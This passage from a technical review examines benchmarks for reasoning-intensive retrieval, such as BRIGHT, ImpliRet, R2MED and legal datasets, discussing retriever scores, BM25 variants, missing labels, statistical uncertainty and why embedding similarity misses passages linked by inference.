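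Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it helps to put an instruction before the query, such as "Retrieve the answer to the question." Instructions raised GritLM's average score from 21.1 to 29.0 but lowered the scores of most older models. Contriever fell from 12.3 to 10.4, and BGE-large, which accepts instructions, fell from 11.2 to 7.5. On one story-completion task, BGE-large dropped from 13.1 to 0.9. The model has to compress the instruction and the query into one vector, and if it hasn't learned to treat the added words as directions, they move the vector away from the content of the question. A single score on a test like this therefore depends on how the model handles instructions as well as how it handles inference.

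Su and colleagues object that people normally search for documents, not answers, and that many RAR-b passages have fewer than ten words. Real corpora seldom contain a ready-made sentence that answers a new problem. A model could therefore score low on RAR-b and still be a good search tool. To find "Planetary days will become shorter", it has to finish the reasoning, but to find a useful page about rotation, it only has to recognise which topic would help.

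RAR-b's builders see their scores as a proxy for how much a retriever could help a language model. They also want the retriever to do more of the reasoning. Given a query about attractions in the state next to Florida, they would like the embedding model to infer Georgia and Alabama itself, without a language model rewriting the query first. RAR-b's tasks isolate that ability better than BRIGHT's. According to *RaDeR* (2025), the mathematics and code tasks are now part of MMTEB, an extended version of MTEB. Matching wording probably helps most on those tasks.

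### A fact that only the passage can supply

The handbag query, which asks which bag costs \$1,600, comes from *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made entirely of generated text. The process begins with a record of one calculation: a base price of 2,000, a change of 0.2, the direction "lower", and the result, 1,600. A language model writes a chat or forum post that contains everything except the result, which appears in the query instead. The passage stays in the dataset only if a second model recovers the full record from it.

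The price in the query, $p_2$, depends on two numbers that only the passage gives, the base price $p_1$ and the discount $r$:

$$p_2=p_1(1-r)$$

A language model that rewrites the query is given only $p_2$, so it can't determine both the original price and the discount. A bag at \$3,200 with 50% off or at \$2,500 with 36% off would fit just as well. If the rewritten query listed such combinations, it would also match passages in which the same numbers give a different price. A passage with a \$2,000 bag and another that is 30% cheaper would match on "2,000", although the cheaper bag costs \$1,400, not \$1,600.

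Rewriting the query is slightly more promising in the benchmark's two other categories. One requires knowledge of the world. For example, the query is about who was in the UK, and the gold passage mentions that Lenna was at Big Ben. A language model could add a list of British landmarks to the query, and one of them might match. The other category requires calculating dates. For example, a message sent on 13 October 2024 mentions something that happened seven days ago, and the query refers to 6 October. A rewritten query could list pairs of dates and intervals, but each date would match every message sent on that day.

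Each of the three categories comes in two styles, chats and forum threads, with 1,500 passages and 1,500 queries per style. That makes 9,000 queries, each with exactly one gold passage. The passages were generated in sets of 30 that share a main speaker or a forum thread. The other 29 passages in a set are very good hard negatives because they resemble the gold passage in nearly everything except the fact in question.

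These sets help in interpreting the scores. Suppose a retriever uses the names and topic in the query to find the right set of 30 and then orders those passages at random. Its expected nDCG@10 is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}=\frac{4.54}{30}=0.151$$

or about 15 on the usual scale. BM25 scored 12.2, and the best retriever in the original tests, an embedding model called Dragon+, scored 14.9. So the best result is roughly what one would expect from finding the right conversation and then guessing. No retriever beat 15 on arithmetic or 13 on dates. On world knowledge, Dragon+ reached 17.5 and ReasonIR, an embedding model trained for reasoning-intensive queries, 18.9. This makes sense if training has placed "Big Ben" somewhat closer to "UK" than to other countries, whereas nothing has placed "20% cheaper than \$2,000" close to "\$1,600".

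Taghavi and colleagues then removed the search step and gave language models the query, the gold passage and up to 29 other passages from the same set. The table shows ROUGE-1 recall, the percentage of words in the correct answer that also occur in the model's answer.

| Language model | Gold passage only | 10 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.9 | 23.2 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 35.1 | 22.9 |
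| o4-mini | 92.7 | 79.6 | 55.5 |

The results in the first column confirm that the inference is easy once the model has the right passage. GPT-4.1's arithmetic score then fell from 92 with one passage to 9 with thirty. Length alone can't explain the drop, because thirty forum posts come to only about 4,300 tokens. Each post also needs its own small calculation before it can be compared with the query.

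Taghavi and colleagues take this as evidence that language models struggle to find the right passages among similar ones. The scores of o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, only partly support this. With 30 passages, it still scored 76 on arithmetic and 75 on world knowledge. Its average is low because its score on dates fell from 74 with 10 passages to 15 with 30. Both OpenAI models date from April 2025, so these figures may not apply to current models.

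### Working on the passages in advance

If the inference has to start from the passage, a search system can make it when it indexes the passage, before anyone has asked a question. In *RL-Index* (2026), a language model writes a rationale for each passage, and the retriever scores the query against the passage and its rationale together. A rationale for the handbag passage could state that the Gucci costs \$1,600, and even BM25 would then find the passage. But the model has to guess which consequences of a passage future queries will need, and a chat that mentions several prices, places and dates has a great many.

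Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower method in *With Argus Eyes*. They trained a small model to predict which named people, places and things a retriever tends to miss, based on the retriever's vectors. For each of these, they took the opening paragraphs of related Wikipedia articles and added copies of the passage mentioning it, with those paragraphs attached. On the world-knowledge part of ImpliRet, this raised the score of NV-Embed-v2, a newer embedding model, from 33.9 to 48.2.

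Adding relevant background paragraphs raised ReasonIR's score from 19.1 to 30.6, but adding random ones raised it only to 19.5. A paragraph about Big Ben can give the passage the link between the landmark and its country that the query needs. The method wouldn't help with the handbag, because no encyclopedia gives the price of one bag relative to another in someone's chat. It helped less on BRIGHT, raising NV-Embed-v2's score from 13.1 to 16.7 on ten of the datasets.

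Wei and colleagues point out that preparing passages in advance saves computation at search time, because no language model has to run for each query. But if the method relies on generated text, a language model has to process every passage beforehand, including the many that nobody will ever look for. This takes little computation for 1,500 chats but a lot for a national collection of statutes.

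### From the facts of a case to a rule

Lawyers regularly search for texts that don't resemble their question. A client describes events, and the lawyer needs the rule that governs them, which a court may have stated in a case about something else. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built two datasets for this kind of search in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*.

Bar Exam QA uses 3,010 multiple-choice questions from American bar exams and a preparation book. Each question describes a short fictional dispute. For the questions from the book, the gold passage is the explanation in the book's answer key. The past exams came without explanations, so a law student researched each question and chose a passage that supports the correct answer. The annotation took about six months. The corpus has about 857,000 passages, mostly paragraphs from court decisions.

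For example, suppose a woman has walked across her neighbour's field to a lake every week for 25 years without asking, and a new owner puts up a fence. She wants to know whether she can make him remove it. A useful passage would give the rule on easements by prescription, under which open and continuous use of someone's land without permission can become a legal right after a set number of years. The passage might come from a case about a drainpipe. A judgment about which of two neighbours has to pay for a fence would share more words with the query but wouldn't answer it.

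Housing Statute QA is built from a database in which legally trained researchers had answered questions about eviction law in each state and cited the relevant statutes. It has 6,853 yes-or-no questions and 1.8 million passages, though each search covers only the statutes of one jurisdiction. Zheng and colleagues split many of the original multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no questions. Each new question kept all the citations from the original, so some of the statutes labelled as relevant may not bear on it.

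They measured recall at rank 10, the share of gold passages that appear in the first ten results. On Bar Exam QA, BM25 scored 5.0 and the embedding model E5-large-v2 scored 7.0. On Natural Questions, the same retrievers scored 40.4 and 68.7. On the housing questions, BM25 found at least one cited statute for 40.8% of the questions and E5-large-v2 for 50.6%.

Word overlap partly explains the difference from ordinary benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights shared words by rarity, the overlap between queries and gold passages averages 0.07 in Bar Exam QA and 0.09 in Housing Statute QA, compared with 0.27 in Natural Questions. COLIEE and CLERC, two earlier legal datasets built from citations in judgments, also average about 0.27. Judges tend to restate the rule of a case when they cite it, so a query taken from the citing text already contains much of the rule. BRIGHT also relies on citations,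 but it uses the question as the query, not the answer that contains the link.

Low recall doesn't prove that a test requires inference. BM25 reaches only 11.8 on CLERC despite the overlap, probably because the documents are whole court decisions. An experiment that used GPT-3.5 to add text to the bar exam questions gives better evidence. Adding paraphrases didn't help, but adding the legal issue and rules that might apply raised recall by 6.3 points for BM25 and 8.9 for E5-large-v2. This suggests that the queries lacked legal reasoning rather than simpler wording.

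On the housing questions, the same method raised BM25's score by 10.3 points but E5-large-v2's by only 2.2. This suggests that much of the difficulty there is vocabulary. A tenant asks about eviction, while the statute may call it "forcible entry and detainer", and an embedding model can learn that the two mean the same. Many of these searches may belong at the second of Su and colleagues' three levels.

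Because every legal question also has a correct answer, the datasets can show whether better search leads to better answers. The language model GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of the housing questions correctly without retrieved statutes, about what guessing would achieve, and about 72% with them. On the bar exam questions, it had trouble applying even the gold passages. A retrieval score measures whether a system finds the right rule, not whether a model can apply it to the facts.

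### From symptoms to an unstated diagnosis

Medical searches often need an intermediate answer. In another invented example, a man wakes with a swollen, very painful big toe after a night of drinking, and his doctor wants to know which test to order. The doctor has to suspect gout first. The useful passage describes checking fluid from the joint for urate crystals, and it may not mention toes or alcohol.

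*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this intermediate answer part of its definition of relevance. A passage is relevant if it supports the diagnosis or other conclusion that the query leaves out. The benchmark has 876 queries in eight datasets. Three datasets, including BRIGHT's Biology dataset, pair StackExchange questions with the pages cited in answers. Three pair exam or clinical questions with encyclopedia articles, textbooks or research papers. In the last two, the query describes a patient and the gold passages are records of other patients with the same diagnosis.

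The labelling process is meant to catch relevant passages that the original sources missed. OpenAI's o3 wrote out the reasoning from each query to its answer. Several retrievers then searched the corpus with the query, the answer and the reasoning, and the passages they returned most often became candidates. GPT-4o rated each candidate from 0 to 10 on how relevant it was to the answer and how well it supported the reasoning. Passages rated at least 8 on both became gold, those rated 4 or below became negatives, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the doubtful ones in between. A medically trained reviewer checked all the data, and a board-certified expert decided the cases the reviewer flagged.

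BM25 averaged 15.1 on R2MED. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, averaged 31.4, about half its score of 63.2 on BEIR. Training on medical text gave no clear advantage, since the best medical embedding model scored 30.2. Scores varied widely across datasets, as the four in the table show. For the last column, o3-mini first worked out an answer, which was then used as the rewritten query.

| Dataset | BM25 | NV-Embed-v2 | NV-Embed-v2 with o3-mini's answer |
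|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Sciences (StackExchange) | 19.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| PMC-Clinical (similar patients) | 21.7 | 39.9 | 50.9 |
| MedXpertQA-Exam (which examination to order) | 0.7 | 10.9 | 29.0 |
| MedQA-Diag (diagnosis) | 2.6 | 16.7 | 40.3 |

The answer more than doubled the scores on the two sets of exam questions but barely changed those on the StackExchange questions. On the datasets with a definite answer, language models that were right more often led to better retrieval. Both results fit the idea that the retrievers lack the unstated diagnosis.

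R2MED contains only text, although doctors also rely on scans and photographs. *MRMR* (2025) and *MM-BRIGHT* (2026) extend reasoning-intensive retrieval to images. *MRMR* has 1,435 queries in 23 fields, and *MM-BRIGHT* has 2,803 queries. On *MRMR*, a text embedding model using image captions written by a language model got the best results, ahead of models that process the images directly.

### What each method gains and gives up

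ImpliRet offers the most control over the inference. Because its builders know the exact calculation behind each query, they can tell from the scores that retrievers find the right conversation but not the right price. They can also generate a fresh version if the old one leaks into training data. R2MED offers some control because it records the intermediate answer, so researchers can test how adding that answer to a search changes the results. For a bar exam question, researchers know the rule but not how many steps lead to it.

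The tests rank in roughly the reverse order on realism. Few people need to search 30 parallel chats in which everyone bought a handbag at a discount. Bar exam disputes are stylised, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, but the passages are real court decisions and the search resembles legal research. The housing questions come from a database meant to help answer tenants' real questions, and R2MED includes real case reports.

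Wei and colleagues describe a trade-off between scale and reliability, in which generated benchmarks can grow easily and human-made ones stay small but trustworthy. The benchmarks' sizes only partly fit this pattern. The two legal datasets have 9,863 queries in total, slightly more than ImpliRet. They could grow this large because most of their queries reuse work that legal researchers had already done, which avoids the time that new annotation takes.

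The labels also fail in different ways. In ImpliRet, there is little doubt about what counts as relevant, but a generated passage can contain an unintended clue or a mistake that the checking model misses. In RAR-b, an answer written for one question can suit another. "Find somewhere to go" is the correct answer to a question about someone who didn't go home one evening, but it would also fit many other questions, which may partly explain why scores on social situations are so low. The problem is probably worst in Bar Exam QA. Courts often restate common rules, so its corpus of 857,000 passages probably contains many good statements of a rule for which only one passage is labelled, and a retriever gets no credit for finding the others. R2MED reduces this problem by searching for missed passages, but the search depends on the retrievers and language models that Zhang and colleagues chose,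 and removing the doubtful passages makes the corpus cleaner than one a doctor would have to search.

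## Scores on the original queries and how far they can be trusted

Most comparisons of retrievers on queries that require reasoning use BRIGHT. Its scores are easiest to interpret when the retriever receives the benchmark's original queries unchanged and was not trained for this kind of search.

### The first results, from 2024

Su and colleagues tested BM25, eight open embedding models and four commercial ones. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over the 12 datasets.

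| Type of retriever | Scores |
|---|---|
| Lexical | BM25 14.5 |
| Open embedding models, under 1 billion parameters | BGE-large 13.7, Instructor-large 14.2, SBERT 14.9 |
| Larger open embedding models | E5-Mistral 17.9, SFR-Embedding-Mistral 18.3, Instructor-XL 18.9, GritLM 21.0, gte-Qwen1.5 22.5 |
| Commercial embedding models | Cohere 16.6, OpenAI 17.9, Voyage 17.9, Google 20.0 |

These scores are low. For a query with four gold passages, a retriever that finds only one of them scores 25 if it ranks that passage second and 20 if it ranks it third. The best model in the test therefore did about as well, on average, as a retriever that finds one useful passage per query and ranks it second or third.

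SFR-Embedding-Mistral led the MTEB leaderboard at the time, with 59.0 on the BEIR datasets. On BRIGHT it scored 18.3 and came fifth, behind the older and much smaller Instructor-XL. A high rank on ordinary retrieval was therefore a poor predictor of rank on BRIGHT.

The fall from 59.0 to 18.3 reflects the queries and corpora more than any special weakness of embeddings at inference, because BM25 also keeps just under a third of its score. In tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, ordinary BM25 averaged 42.5 on BEIR and 13.7 on BRIGHT.

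Su and colleagues give the best score as 24.3 in the text of their paper but 22.5 in their table, and some baselines also differ slightly between tables. The lower figure is the one to use because it matches the public leaderboard and *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reproduced it after re-indexing every corpus. Its scores on individual datasets were consistently within half a point of the originals.

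### General-purpose models since then

General-purpose embedding models have made little progress on BRIGHT since 2024. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports scores for two recent models with 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-Embedding-4B averages 64.1 on the ten English retrieval datasets in the current version of MTEB and 16.3 on BRIGHT. Octen-Embedding-4B averages 61.2 on the same MTEB datasets and 17.8 on BRIGHT. The highest score for a general-purpose model in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* was 23.3, for GTE-Qwen2, less than a point above the best score of 2024.

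*Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models had state-of-the-art results at the end of November 2026 on RTEB, a newer leaderboard for retrieval. *NVIDIA Nemotron embeddings for agentic search in OpenSearch* (Zong, Saberi Movahed and Yang, 2026) compares the family's 1-billion-parameter model with bge-m3, an older open model, on BRIGHT. A single search with bge-m3 scored 13.6, and switching to Nemotron improved scores by up to 65%. If the largest gain applies to that search, Nemotron scored about 22. A small model would then match the best large one of 2024, but it would still miss most of the gold passages.

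ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding has been on the leaderboard with a score of 27.2 since May 2025. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists it among the methods tailored to reasoning-intensive retrieval, so it isn't a clear example of a general-purpose model.

Scores from different papers are sometimes inconsistent. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports only 14.0 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, less than the 16.3 for the version half its size. The larger model may be worse at this task, but a difference in setup seems more likely. For example, the instruction placed before the query varies. Castorini, the group that maintains the search toolkits Anserini and Pyserini, publishes the exact commands for its BRIGHT runs. One model gets a generic instruction about answering "a web search query", while another gets an instruction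 that names the dataset and asks for passages that help answer the post. As the RAR-b results showed, changing the instruction can move an embedding model's score by several points.

### Datasets where the order changes

The averages hide some large reversals. The table below shows three of the 12 datasets. The BM25 scores come from Su and colleagues' original test, the BGE-large scores from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, the Contriever and GritLM scores from *GEM* (2026), and the Seed1.5-Embedding scores from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*. The rest come from *Reasoning Quality Matters*.

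| Retriever | Stack Overflow | Pony | Theorem statements | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.4 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 14.5 |
| Contriever | 9.6 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| BGE-large | 11.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 13.8 |
| Sentence-T5-XXL | 10.8 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 17.4 |
| GritLM | 11.6 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 15.0 | 1.9 | 22.5 | 16.3 |
| Octen-Embedding-4B | 16.3 | 2.1 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
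| Seed1.5-Embedding | 25.4 | 4.9 | 30.5 | 27.2 |

On Stack Overflow, BM25 beats every embedding model in the table except Seed1.5-Embedding. Programmers' posts are full of function and library names and error messages. These strings are rare, so BM25 weights them heavily, and a page that contains the same string is often the right one. An embedding model has to fit the string into one vector along with everything else in the post.

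BM25's advantage on Stack Overflow is limited to the top of the ranking. In Castorini's runs, BGE-large had 53% of the gold passages in its first 100 results, compared with 46% for the strongest version of BM25. BGE-large found more of the gold passages but ranked them too low to count towards nDCG@10. BM25 would therefore be better for a reader who looks at ten results, but BGE-large would give a reranker more gold passages among 100 candidates.

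Contriever has the worst average in the table, yet it scores nearly eight times as high as Qwen3-Embedding-4B on Pony, possibly because Pony tasks share so many of their gold passages. A model whose vectors capture little more than "instructions for writing Pony code" would return general parts of the manual for every task and would often be right, while a model that captures the subject of each task more precisely would give a higher rank to passages that happen to mention that subject. If this is correct, a high score on Pony is not good evidence of inference, and a low score may partly result from doing well at ordinary retrieval.

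On the theorem statements, BM25 and the smaller embedding models retrieve almost nothing relevant, while GritLM, Qwen3-Embedding-4B and Octen-Embedding-4B score between 21 and 30. The problems share so little wording with their theorems that a model can only connect them if it has learned some mathematics. These three models are built on large language models, which were trained on a lot of mathematical text before being adapted to produce vectors. That probably explains their lead better than size does, because Sentence-T5-XXL, a 2021 model similar in size to the two 4-billion-parameter models, scores only 11.7.

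Combining lexical and embedding retrievers helps because they succeed on different queries. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues combined BM25, a word-counting formula, with BGE-large, a small network, by putting their document scores on the same scale and averaging them. The two score 14.8 and 13.8 on their own in that test and 17.7 together, almost as much as E5-Mistral or OpenAI's model scored in 2024. The researchers also tried SPLADE-v3, a network that assigns weights to words, including related words that aren't in the text. It scored 15.6 alone and 17.5 when combined with BM25.

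The other method they used, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. A passage gets

$$\frac{1}{k+r_1}+\frac{1}{k+r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its ranks in the two lists and $k$ is usually 60. A passage at rank 15 in both lists gets 0.027. A passage at rank 1 in one list and missing from the first 1,000 in the other gets only 0.017. On Pony, BM25 scored 7.9 and BGE-large 3.4, but this combination scored 15.7. Many gold passages must therefore have been just outside the top ten in both lists, and agreement between the lists was enough to move them up.

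### Two versions of BM25

When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues first tried to reproduce the BM25 score, they got 13.7 instead of 14.5. The reason was an under-documented choice in the original code. Ordinary BM25 counts a word's contribution once for each time it occurs in the query, so a word that occurs ten times has ten times the effect. Su and colleagues had instead applied the BM25 formula to the query as well, treating it as if it were another document:

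$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\mathrm{idf}_t^{\,2}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_{td}}{k_1\,\ell(d)+\mathrm{tf}_{td}}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_{tq}}{k_1\,\ell(q)+\mathrm{tf}_{tq}}$$

Here $\mathrm{idf}_t$ is the rarity weight, $\mathrm{tf}_{tq}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the query, and $\ell(x)=1-b+b\,|x|/L_{\text{ave}}$ adjusts for length. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call this query-side BM25. Compared with the ordinary formula, it limits the effect of repetition in the query and squares the rarity weight.

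For short queries this makes almost no difference, since people who type a few keywords rarely repeat them. But BRIGHT's queries are long. Robotics posts average 200 tokens and often include pasted code or log output, while the passages in that corpus average 32 tokens.

Suppose such a post contains the word "node" ten times, with a rarity weight of 2, and "lidar" once, with a weight of 6. Ordinary BM25 gives an average-length passage 10 × 2 = 20 points for one mention of "node" and 6 points for one mention of "lidar". A passage about nodes in general would score much higher than one about lidar, even if the poster's problem is with the lidar.

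With the settings that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used ($k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$), the query-side factor in a post of this length is 1.48 for ten occurrences and 0.50 for one. Ten mentions now count only about three times as much as one. The points become

$$\text{node: } 2^2\times 1.48=5.9\qquad\qquad \text{lidar: } 6^2\times 0.50=18.0$$

and the passage about the lidar wins.

Query-side weighting can also lower scores when the repeated word is the post's topic and the rare word is incidental. It raised the score on seven of BRIGHT's datasets, lowered it on four and left one unchanged. Robotics rose from 10.9 to 13.9, Pony from 4.3 to 7.9 and the theorem statements from 2.1 to 4.9, while Economics fell from 16.5 to 15.2.

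The benefit also shrinks for very long queries, because the length adjustment grows until it cancels the limit on repetition. In the longest Robotics post, which has 1,594 tokens, ten mentions of a word again count about seven times as much as one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues recommend the method for queries of roughly 16 to 256 tokens.

Their own query-side average is 14.8 because their software rounds each passage's length to store it in a single byte. With exact lengths, they got 14.5. *GEM* also reports a BM25 average of 14.8, but the scores behind it are different, with 13.0 instead of 10.4 on the TheoremQA questions. Details like these can easily produce a gap of a few tenths of a point between two papers.

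On average scores, the choice of BM25 version affects comparisons with embedding models only near the bottom of the table. BGE-large, at 13.8, is level with ordinary BM25 and a point behind the query-side version, so whether a small embedding model "loses to BM25" on BRIGHT depends on how BM25 counts repeated words. The 7-billion-parameter models score higher on average than both versions. On individual datasets, the choice can matter for recent models too. Octen-Embedding-4B ties with ordinary BM25 on Stack Overflow, at 16.3, but trails the query-side version by more than two points.

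Query-side BM25 scored lower than ordinary BM25 on two other benchmarks, with 40.9 against 42.5 on BEIR and 36.3 against 38.5 on MIRACL, which is multilingual. BRIGHT's lexical baseline therefore suits BRIGHT's queries but is not better in general. Using it on BRIGHT seems fair, since several of the embedding models also got instructions written for the task, but it should not be carried over to benchmarks with short queries.

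### Broken passages and what cleaning them changed

The empty passages in BRIGHT's StackExchange corpora can't affect a lexical ranking, but an embedding model still assigns each one a vector, which could be close to a query's vector.

Blank space at the end of a passage can change its embedding. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used Diver, a model trained for reasoning-intensive retrieval, to embed the same AoPS passage with two codebases. The vectors were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. When the researchers removed the blank space at the end of the passage in one codebase, the similarity fell to 0.87. They suspect that models trained on mathematics and code are especially sensitive to spacing, which carries meaning in those texts.

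Chen and colleagues cleaned the StackExchange corpora for BRIGHT+ with two procedures. For the gold parts of a page, a language model could delete headers, edit buttons and donation banners but had to keep every labelled sentence word for word. For the rest, it deleted anything that wasn't article text and returned nothing if no article text remained. Keeping the labelled sentences intact avoids damaging the labels, but because gold and irrelevant text were cleaned differently, a model trained on the cleaned corpus might learn to tell them apart by their form.

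Retrieval scores rose for a range of retrievers after the cleaning. The cleaned corpora have only one twenty-eighth as many passages, so even a random ranking would find more gold passages. The new passages are also longer and more complete, which gives a retriever more words and context to match. Both changes make the search easier without requiring more inference, so the original scores may not have understated the retrievers' abilities by as much as the scores rose. Scores on BRIGHT+ are useful for comparing retrievers on clean text, but they shouldn't be compared with scores on BRIGHT.

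### Relevant passages without a label

A missing label does more damage than a broken passage, because it penalises a retriever for a correct result. Suppose a query has four labelled gold passages, and a retriever puts an equally good but unlabelled passage at rank 1 and two of the gold passages at ranks 2 and 5. This ranking scores 40, but it would score 68 if the missing label were added.

Some missing labels are easy to find because BRIGHT sometimes labels only one of two identical passages in a corpus as gold. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues extended the label to every copy in the StackExchange datasets and recomputed the scores. The averages rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The largest change on a single dataset was 0.5 points for BGE-large and SPLADE-v3, but 1.4 for ReasonEmbed, a much stronger model trained for this task. The missing labels lower the scores of strong retrievers more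 because these models find more of the unlabelled copies.

These corrections cover only exact copies. The number of unlabelled passages that explain the same thing in other words is harder to estimate. *MRMR*, a multimodal benchmark, reports a manual check of 120 highly ranked documents for its knowledge questions, which found that 2.5% were relevant but unlabelled. Its annotators had been asked to look for related queries and share labels across those queries, so this rate may be lower than BRIGHT's. Even at 2.5%, between a fifth and a quarter of top-ten lists would contain at least one unlabelled relevant passage. Zhao and colleagues regard BRIGHT's gold sets as too narrow and re-annotated the StackExchange queries.

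*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines the same problem in conversational search, where a system looks up documents during a dialogue. It focuses on cases where the retriever found no labelled document but a language model judged the retrieved text sufficient to answer the question. A small language model answered correctly from that text about two thirds of the time. Some of the documents counted as misses were nearly word-for-word copies of a labelled document under another identifier. As on BRIGHT, the labelling errors made strong retrievers look worse than they were.

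Missing labels are therefore unlikely to explain why BM25 and BGE-large score about 14. They matter more for the best systems and could make progress near the top of the leaderboard look smaller than it is.

### How much of a difference is chance

BRIGHT's datasets have between 76 and 194 queries, and results vary a lot from one query to the next. As a rough model, suppose that a retriever scores 50 on a third of the queries and zero on the others. Its true average is 16.7, and the standard deviation across queries is about 24. With 100 queries, the 95% interval around a measured average is

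$$\pm\,1.96\times\frac{23.6}{\sqrt{100}}=\pm\,4.6$$

A score of 17 on one dataset would then be consistent with a true value between about 12 and 22. For the 76 queries on theorem statements, the interval is slightly wider, at ±5.3. Averaging over all 12 datasets narrows the interval to about ±1.3.

By this estimate, the lead of gte-Qwen1.5 over BM25 in 2024 is real. E5-Mistral, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and Instructor-XL are within a point of one another, so their order could change with a new sample of questions, as could the order of BM25 and the three small embedding models. Comparing two retrievers query by query narrows the interval, since a difficult query tends to lower both scores. However, the interval should be wider than the formula gives, because the queries are not fully independent. Several AoPS problems can depend on one theorem, and a retriever that misses the connection once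 will probably miss it every time.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared their two versions of BM25, treating each dataset as one observation. Query-side weighting raised the score on the leaderboard's own measure by 1.1 points, the discrepancy that prompted their study. That gain had a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.1 and didn't meet their threshold for statistical significance. The gain in recall over the first 100 results, from 34.7% to 39.0%, did meet that threshold.

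Averaging unlike tasks would be a problem even with a larger sample. Sentence-T5-XXL, a model from 2021, averages 17.4 on BRIGHT and Qwen3-Embedding-4B averages 16.3, but this order depends on one dataset, Pony, where Sentence-T5-XXL leads by almost 15 points. Without Pony, Sentence-T5-XXL would average 17.4 and Qwen3-Embedding-4B 17.6. Sentence-T5-XXL is ahead on the StackExchange datasets, by 21.5 to 18.7, and behind on the three theorem datasets, by 8.3 to 14.0. Someone choosing a retriever for background reading should therefore pick a different model from someone choosing one for mathematics, which the overall scores don't show.

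BM25 averages 17.2 on the seven StackExchange datasets, only 1.5 points less than Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Most of the newer model's overall lead comes from the theorem datasets.

### Whether the gold passages help to answer the questions

A low retrieval score matters most if the missing passages would have been useful. Su and colleagues tested whether passages helped by having a language model from 2024 answer the StackExchange questions with and without the gold passages. Its answers scored 81.8 out of 100 with them and 77.7 without.

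The passages that people cited improved the answer score by 4.1 points, which is evidence that the labels are meaningful. But the size of that gain also limits how much a better retriever could improve the answers in this setting. If the benefit grew in proportion to nDCG@10, replacing BM25 with the best embedding model of 2024 would have raised the answer score by about a third of a point. That difference would be very hard to detect with 749 questions.

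The gap may be small because the model had already learned most of what the passages contain. The causes of salt build-up in flowerpots are widely explained on the web, and the training data may even have included the original posts and their answers. Alternatively, the scoring may have been too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a better one. Current models have more knowledge than those of 2024, so the gap on the same questions has probably narrowed.

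Retrieval is still useful. The relevant statutes helped GPT-4o-mini far more on the housing-law questions, because the answers depended on the text of a particular state's law. The same would hold for questions about a company's internal documents or anything written after a model's training. People also want sources they can check, even when a model can answer accurately without them. BRIGHT's StackExchange questions test whether a retriever can identify a helpful passage, but they are a poor measure of how much language models benefit from retrieval.

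## Why embedding similarity misses passages linked by inference

Most embedding models score around 20 on BRIGHT, and missing labels and chance can't explain scores that low. There are four plausible explanations, each with a different remedy. The training pairs may teach the model to match paraphrases, in which case it needs better pairs. The model encodes the query in a single pass, before any passage is available to compare it with, so it may need more computation per query. It may lack the relevant knowledge and need training on more text. Its vectors may have too few dimensions to represent every combination of relevant passages, in which case they need to be longer. More than one of these explanations could be true.

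### A toy case in three dimensions

Suppose an embedding model had only three dimensions, which stood for the sea, boiling and dissolved salt. The query about drinking boiled seawater mentions the sea and boiling but not salt, so its vector might be (1, 1, 0). A page about cooking lobsters in boiling seawater is a hard negative and might get (1, 0.8, 0). The gold passage, on the salt that stays behind when water boils, might get (0, 0.5, 1). The cosine between the query and the gold passage is

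$$\frac{1\cdot 0+1\cdot 0.5+0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{1.25}}=0.32$$

The lobster page scores 0.99 and ranks first by a wide margin. Suppose the query vector also contained the concept a reader would infer, salt, with a value of 1.5.

| Passage | Vector | Cosine with query (1, 1, 0) | Cosine with query (1, 1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobsters in boiling seawater | (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Salt left behind by boiling | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.32 | 0.87 |

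The gold passage now ranks above the lobster page, although the passages and the formula haven't changed. If the query's value for salt were only 0.5, the lobster page would still score higher, 0.94 to 0.60. The gold passage ranks higher only when that value exceeds about 1.07, slightly more than the value for either concept the query mentions.

These vectors are invented, and the dimensions of a real embedding don't have names. But the example suggests that cosine similarity isn't the problem, since the right passage scores highest when the query vector is right. We still need to explain why the encoder doesn't produce that vector.

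Results from code search also suggest that embeddings capture the topic of a text better than the details that make it useful. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tests whether the code a retriever finds works when executed. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 had a working snippet in its first ten results for all 939 queries, but ranked one first for only 33.1% of them. Thirteen embedding models ranked a working snippet first for fewer than 10% of queries, yet twelve of those had one in their first five results for 80% to 89% of queries.

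### Training pairs that reward paraphrase

Contrastive training needs pairs of queries and relevant passages. A common source is MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with labelled passages. In pairs like these, the passage usually states the answer, so it is on the same topic as the query and often uses the same words.

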